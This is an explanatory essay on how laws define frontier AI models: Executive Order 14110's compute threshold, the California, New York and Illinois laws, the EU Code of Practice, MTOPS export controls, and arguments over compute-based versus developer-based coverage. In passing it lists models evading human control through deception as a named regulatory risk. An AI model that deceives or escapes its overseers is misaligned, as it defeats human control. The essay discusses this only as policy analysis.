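OpenAI wrote the threshold it applied to Astra, so it knew what it had been worried about. The people who apply a law usually didn't write it, so drafters often add examples or numbers to a general description to make their meaning clearer. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, used a general description, examples and numbers.

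### The parts of Executive Order 14110

The order required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models". According to the text quoted in *Legal Considerations*, a model had to meet five conditions to be one:

- Its developer trained it on broad data.
- It generally used self-supervision, which means learning by predicting parts of its own training data.
- It had at least tens of billions of parameters.
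- It was useful in a wide range of contexts.
- It performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The order gave three examples, introduced by the words "such as by", of how a model might pose such a risk. The model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in many kinds of target. Or it might evade human control through deception. A model with one of these abilities met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop customers from using that ability.

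A company would have struggled to tell whether its model met the fifth condition. The order therefore required the Department of Commerce to write technical conditions for the reporting duty and update them regularly. Until the department did so, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

This provisional threshold determined who had to report. Suppose one company used 5 × 10^25 operations to train a model that could guide a novice through making nerve gas, while another used 2 × 10^26 to train a harmless one. The first model would fit the description and one of the examples, but only the second company would have had to report. The provisional threshold was the only one that ever applied, because Commerce proposed a permanent rule with the same figure of 10^26 in September 2024 but hadn't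 finished it when the order was revoked.

The description and the examples explained why the government wanted the reports, and they would have guided Commerce in choosing a better threshold. If researchers had shown that no model could deceive anyone, the third example would have been wrong, but no company's duties would have changed. At first, the threshold covered no existing model. *Legal Considerations* puts the most capable models of the time at 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so the order was aimed at the next generation.

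### How courts read examples beside general words

If cases had depended on the description, someone would eventually have asked a court whether it covered more than the three examples. Courts traditionally answer such questions with a rule called *ejusdem generis*, Latin for "of the same kind". Under this rule, judges read general words that follow a list of specific things as covering only things of the same kind.

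In *Yates v. United States* (2015), a fisherman had thrown undersized fish overboard to hide them from inspectors. Prosecutors charged him under a law that was passed after a series of accounting scandals and prohibited destroying "any record, document, or tangible object". The Supreme Court overturned his conviction, even though a fish is a tangible object. Four of the five justices in the majority relied partly on this rule to conclude that the law covered only objects that people use to record or preserve information.

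The rule doesn't remove the difficulty with examples, because a judge still has to decide which shared feature defines the category. Records and documents are also both physical evidence, and the fish would have counted under that reading. Four justices dissented in *Yates*.

The rule also fits Executive Order 14110 less well, since the order's general words come first and its examples follow "such as". American copyright law has the same structure, allowing fair use of a work for purposes "such as" criticism, comment, teaching and research. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the Supreme Court treated these purposes as illustrations, as the copyright statute requires, and held that a rap group's parody of a pop song could be fair use although parody isn't listed. The Court still supported this conclusion by comparing parody with criticism and comment, which shows that examples can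 influence how judges apply a general phrase even when they don't limit it.

Examples that have too little in common can make a law worse. A federal sentencing law once gave longer sentences to people with earlier convictions for burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives, or any other conduct that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". In 2008 the Supreme Court decided that the law didn't cover drunk driving, because the listed crimes typically involve purposeful, violent and aggressive conduct. Judges kept disagreeing about other crimes, and in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) the Court struck down the general phrase as unconstitutionally vague. The phrase "tasks that pose a serious risk to security" is rather similar to the one the Court struck down, though courts tolerate more vagueness in civil rules than in criminal ones.

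### Mass persuasion under the order

None of the order's three examples mentions persuasion, such as a model's ability to talk millions of people into refusing a vaccine or withdrawing their savings from sound banks.

A company trying to keep this model outside the definition would argue that the examples are all of one kind. Weapons, cyberattacks and escape from human control get past people's defences, while persuasion works through their own choices, and advertisers and politicians do it legally. The drafters could easily have named persuasion, which was on the well-known list that Shevlane and colleagues published five months earlier. The company would add that judges prefer to avoid readings that might restrict free speech.

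The government would answer that "such as" introduces illustrations, and that a run on the banks or an epidemic is the sort of harm the general words describe. The third example also involves deception, which affects people's beliefs. Escaping human control has so little in common with helping someone make nerve gas that any category that includes both must be broad.

The government's reading seems better, because the order stated which interests it protected and this model would threaten two of them. But a judge could reasonably have disagreed. The dispute would not have affected reporting, since a company only had to count operations.

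### Three state laws and a European code

California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier AI that share most of their definitions. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and later signed an amended version, according to Pozza, Scott and White. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

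The European Union's counterpart is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter names four risks that the makers of the most capable models must always assess.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | trained on broad data, general in output, adaptable to many tasks | same | same | general-purpose model with systemic risk |
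| Harm described | death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | same | same | large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society |
| Dangers named | expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or certain serious crimes without human oversight; evading control | same | same | the same four types of weapon; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
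| Other dangers covered? | no | no | no | yes |
| Numerical trigger | more than 10^26 operations; most duties also need over $500 million in yearly revenue | same | same | 10^25 operations, as a presumption in the AI Act |
| Who can update it | the legislature, with yearly official advice from 2027 | the legislature, with yearly official advice from 2028 | the legislature, with yearly official advice from 2029 | the AI Office encourages reviews, at no fixed interval |

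The New York entries come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois entries from an engrossed (pre-signature) text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the signed Illinois law as closely following the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws.

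In these state laws, as in the executive order, the compute threshold decides which models are covered. Unlike the order's examples, which only illustrated its definition, the dangers named in the state laws are part of the definition. The laws define "catastrophic risk" as a risk of great harm from a model "doing any of the following", and then list three dangers. There are no general words for a court to stretch or narrow, so *ejusdem generis* does not apply.

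The model that talks people out of a vaccine would therefore pose no catastrophic risk under the state laws, even if thousands died, unless it had also escaped somebody's control. A model that persuaded people to hand over their savings might qualify, because the laws cover theft by false pretense. But the loss has to come from "a single incident". If the model cheated 10,000 people out of $200,000 each, a court would have to decide whether the $2 billion loss came from one incident or 10,000. A stock market panic wouldn't count under New York's law, because a fall in the value of shares isn't property damage there.

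The European code treats the same model very differently. Its fourth named risk is manipulation that distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Companies that sign the code must also look for systemic risks it doesn't name. This requirement covers more risks than the named list alone, but companies are less sure when they have looked hard enough.

None of the three state laws defines "dangerous capability". Late amendments to California's SB 53 merged a separate definition of dangerous capabilities into "catastrophic risk", according to a California State Assembly analysis. Under the text archived by AGORA, each large developer must publish its own thresholds for capabilities that could pose such a risk. The law thus describes the harm and lets developers specify which capabilities could lead to it, in documents such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.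 The New York and Illinois laws do the same.

Letting companies set their own thresholds makes the law easier to write, but two companies can then comply with different thresholds for the same ability. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That defence is fair while the duties are mostly to publish and report. It would be weaker if a state started to forbid the release of dangerous models, because each company would then help decide which of its own models it could not release.

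### Three calendars for one definition

Earlier drafts of California's SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general change the definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The final version instead lets the Department of Technology recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

The California Department of Technology accepted public comments until June 1, 2026, through a form on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Its first recommendations are due on January 1, 2027. An August 2026 copy of the state's register, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows that none had been filed.

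New York's first report is due a year after California's, and Illinois's a year after that. If California raised its threshold to 10^27 operations in 2027 and the other states waited for their own reports, a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would be a frontier model in New York and Illinois but not in California, even though all three states started with the same definition. New York's act also has a section on rulemaking, but *Legal Considerations* explains that a regulation can generally clarify a statute's definition, not override it.

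A federal definition could bring the states' definitions back into line. SB 53 requires the department to align its advice with any definition in federal law, as far as this suits the act's purposes. No federal statute appears to define "frontier model" as of December 2026. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was still urging the federal government to adopt national rules, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that recommendations California published on November 18 were meant to close a federal oversight "gap".

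### Supercomputers and the MTOPS limit

In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which other countries could use to design nuclear weapons. The rules defined a supercomputer by a minimum speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and officials could raise that minimum.

Ordinary computers soon reached the export limits. From 1996, selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to military customers in countries such as China and Russia required a licence. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as powerful enough to fall under the export rules. The government kept raising the limit, to 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002, a 95-fold rise in six years, or a doubling about every eleven months.

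*Legal Considerations* reports that the Clinton administration had to revise the limit repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best", partly because buyers had learned to link ordinary computers together. Fifty machines rated at 4,000 MTOPS each nominally total 200,000 MTOPS, but each was far below the 2002 limit. No limit on single machines could have solved this without also restricting office computers. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure.

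A compute threshold for AI could fail in both ways. The number becomes out of date as computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve, but an official can update it. The threshold also applies to only one model at a time. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that developers are building systems in which many small models divide up a task. They doubt that hundreds of small models working in parallel are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train. If they are right, updating the number won't be enough, and someone will need the power to change what is measured.

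### How far an agency may go

Congress could give a federal agency that power, but recent court decisions have made such power less secure. For forty years, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now follow an agency's interpretation only as far as it persuades them, unless Congress has given the agency authority to settle the matter.

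*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a case about electric motors. Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower isn't small. The court upheld the definition because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today a court might decide for itself which motors count as small. An agency that interpreted "frontier model" without clear authority from Congress would also risk having a court replace its definition.

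Congress could solve this by authorising the agency explicitly. But if it authorises the agency only to adjust a compute figure, the agency may be unable to act when compute stops being the right measure, as happened with MTOPS. If it lets the agency define "frontier model" however it likes, two other doctrines could create legal problems. The nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This requirement is easy to satisfy now, but some lawyers expect the Supreme Court to make it stricter. The major questions doctrine requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance.

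Suppose a statute lets the Commerce Department set and update "technical conditions" for frontier models, and the department uses a compute threshold for ten years. Then someone invents a powerful kind of AI that takes very little compute to train, and the department adds a capability test to cover it. *Legal Considerations* argues that a court skeptical of regulation might reject the new test because Congress hadn't clearly approved such a large expansion.

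Arnold and Bernardo (2025) suggest a middle way in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on California's plans. The legislature would state the purpose of the definition and limit future changes to it. For example, an update could cover only models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially increase the risk of a named harm. The legislature would also set review dates and specify the evidence that officials must consider. This would reassure companies that a law about extreme risks won't spread to ordinary chatbots. It could also help in court, since judges would have a standard for checking the agency's work. Someone would still have to decide which models "substantially increase" a risk, so the law would still rely on a general description to limit whoever sets the threshold.

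### What should carry the weight

Arnold and Bernardo think compute should be the main test for now, combined with other measures. Companies can estimate it early, and most models are so far above or below the threshold that disputes about how to count compute will rarely matter.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that compute no longer tracks ability closely enough. In September 2024, shortly before the veto of California's SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at programming and mathematics but almost certainly used less compute than the bill's threshold. They also expect training compute to become harder to count. It is unclear, for example, whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, whether training ever ends if a model keeps learning while customers use it, and whether a cheap model should be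 covered if a covered model invented its more efficient design. States could answer these questions differently, and companies could choose whichever counting method kept them under the threshold.

Arnold and Bernardo argue that training compute still matters despite the problem of small models. When two models use the same amount of compute to answer a question, the one trained with more compute tends to do better. They accept that some specialised models are exceptions, and recommend using compute as a first filter, followed by capability tests.

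When a law combines a compute threshold with a description of dangerous capability, its coverage and the amount of testing it requires depend on whether a model must meet both conditions or only one. Suppose 20 of 200 models are dangerous, 30 models are above the threshold, 12 of those 30 are dangerous, and officials have a perfect test of capability. If a model must meet both conditions, officials test only the 30 models above the threshold, so the law covers 12 dangerous models and misses the other 8. If either condition is enough, the law covers all 20 dangerous models and 18 harmless ones, but officials have to test the 170 models below the threshold.

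Others would base the law mainly on a description of dangerous capabilities, which is closer to what people fear and doesn't go out of date when algorithms improve. But capabilities are hard to measure, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this approach also creates a bad incentive. If finding a dangerous capability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for it. That could be very harmful, because the public relies on these companies for most of what it knows about their models.

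If a law applies only to models known to have dangerous abilities, a company can avoid it by not testing for them. A legislature can reduce this problem by basing the duty to test on something else, such as compute, which works well for large models but not for small ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves accept that it might be reasonable to impose extra duties on a developer whose model *clearly* shows a highly dangerous ability, though they want any such rule written cautiously.

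A definition based on regulators' familiarity with a model, like the chemical inventory described earlier, is meant to guard against surprises, but nobody has a measure of familiarity. *Legal Considerations* says a law would probably have to use some proxy for unknown capabilities or let a regulator sort models by a set procedure. Arnold and Bernardo's exemptions suggest such a procedure. A model might enter the category because of its compute and leave it after some months of use without materially contributing to a particular risk. The law could make the exemption temporary and require evidence for it.

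This seems a more practical use of familiarity than deciding which models enter. But months without an incident are weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters, so regulators would need to study the model as well as wait. If incidents happen independently at a steady average rate, a year with none is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of almost three a year.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers instead of models. Their sample wording covers a company that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks, where one failure of internal control can make a safe product risky overnight, rather than to drug makers, whose pills don't usually become more dangerous after leaving the factory. Some dangers don't come from any particular model, such as a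 spy stealing the design of a new algorithm or an employee sabotaging a safety system. Officials would also no longer need to decide when an updated model becomes a new one, because a covered company could report at regular intervals on everything it was building.

A company could try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that the splitting would be easy to notice with so few companies at the frontier. SB 53 likewise counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates.

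Rules for big spenders work less well for dangerous models made by small companies. If the ability to help make biological weapons spread to models well behind the frontier, such rules would miss most of those models. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the biggest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules, which is true but leaves the small companies uncovered. They admit they have no very good answer for those companies beyond heavy investment in society's defences. Arnold and Bernardo would start from the models for a related reason. They argue that the special challenges come from the models' characteristics, while the companies that make them vary considerably.

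The state laws already mix the two approaches, since compute determines who is a frontier developer and revenue determines who is a large one. A test based on revenue can give a very different result from one based on spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would cover a start-up that earned $50 million last year and spent $2 billion training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Under SB 53, the same start-up would have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.
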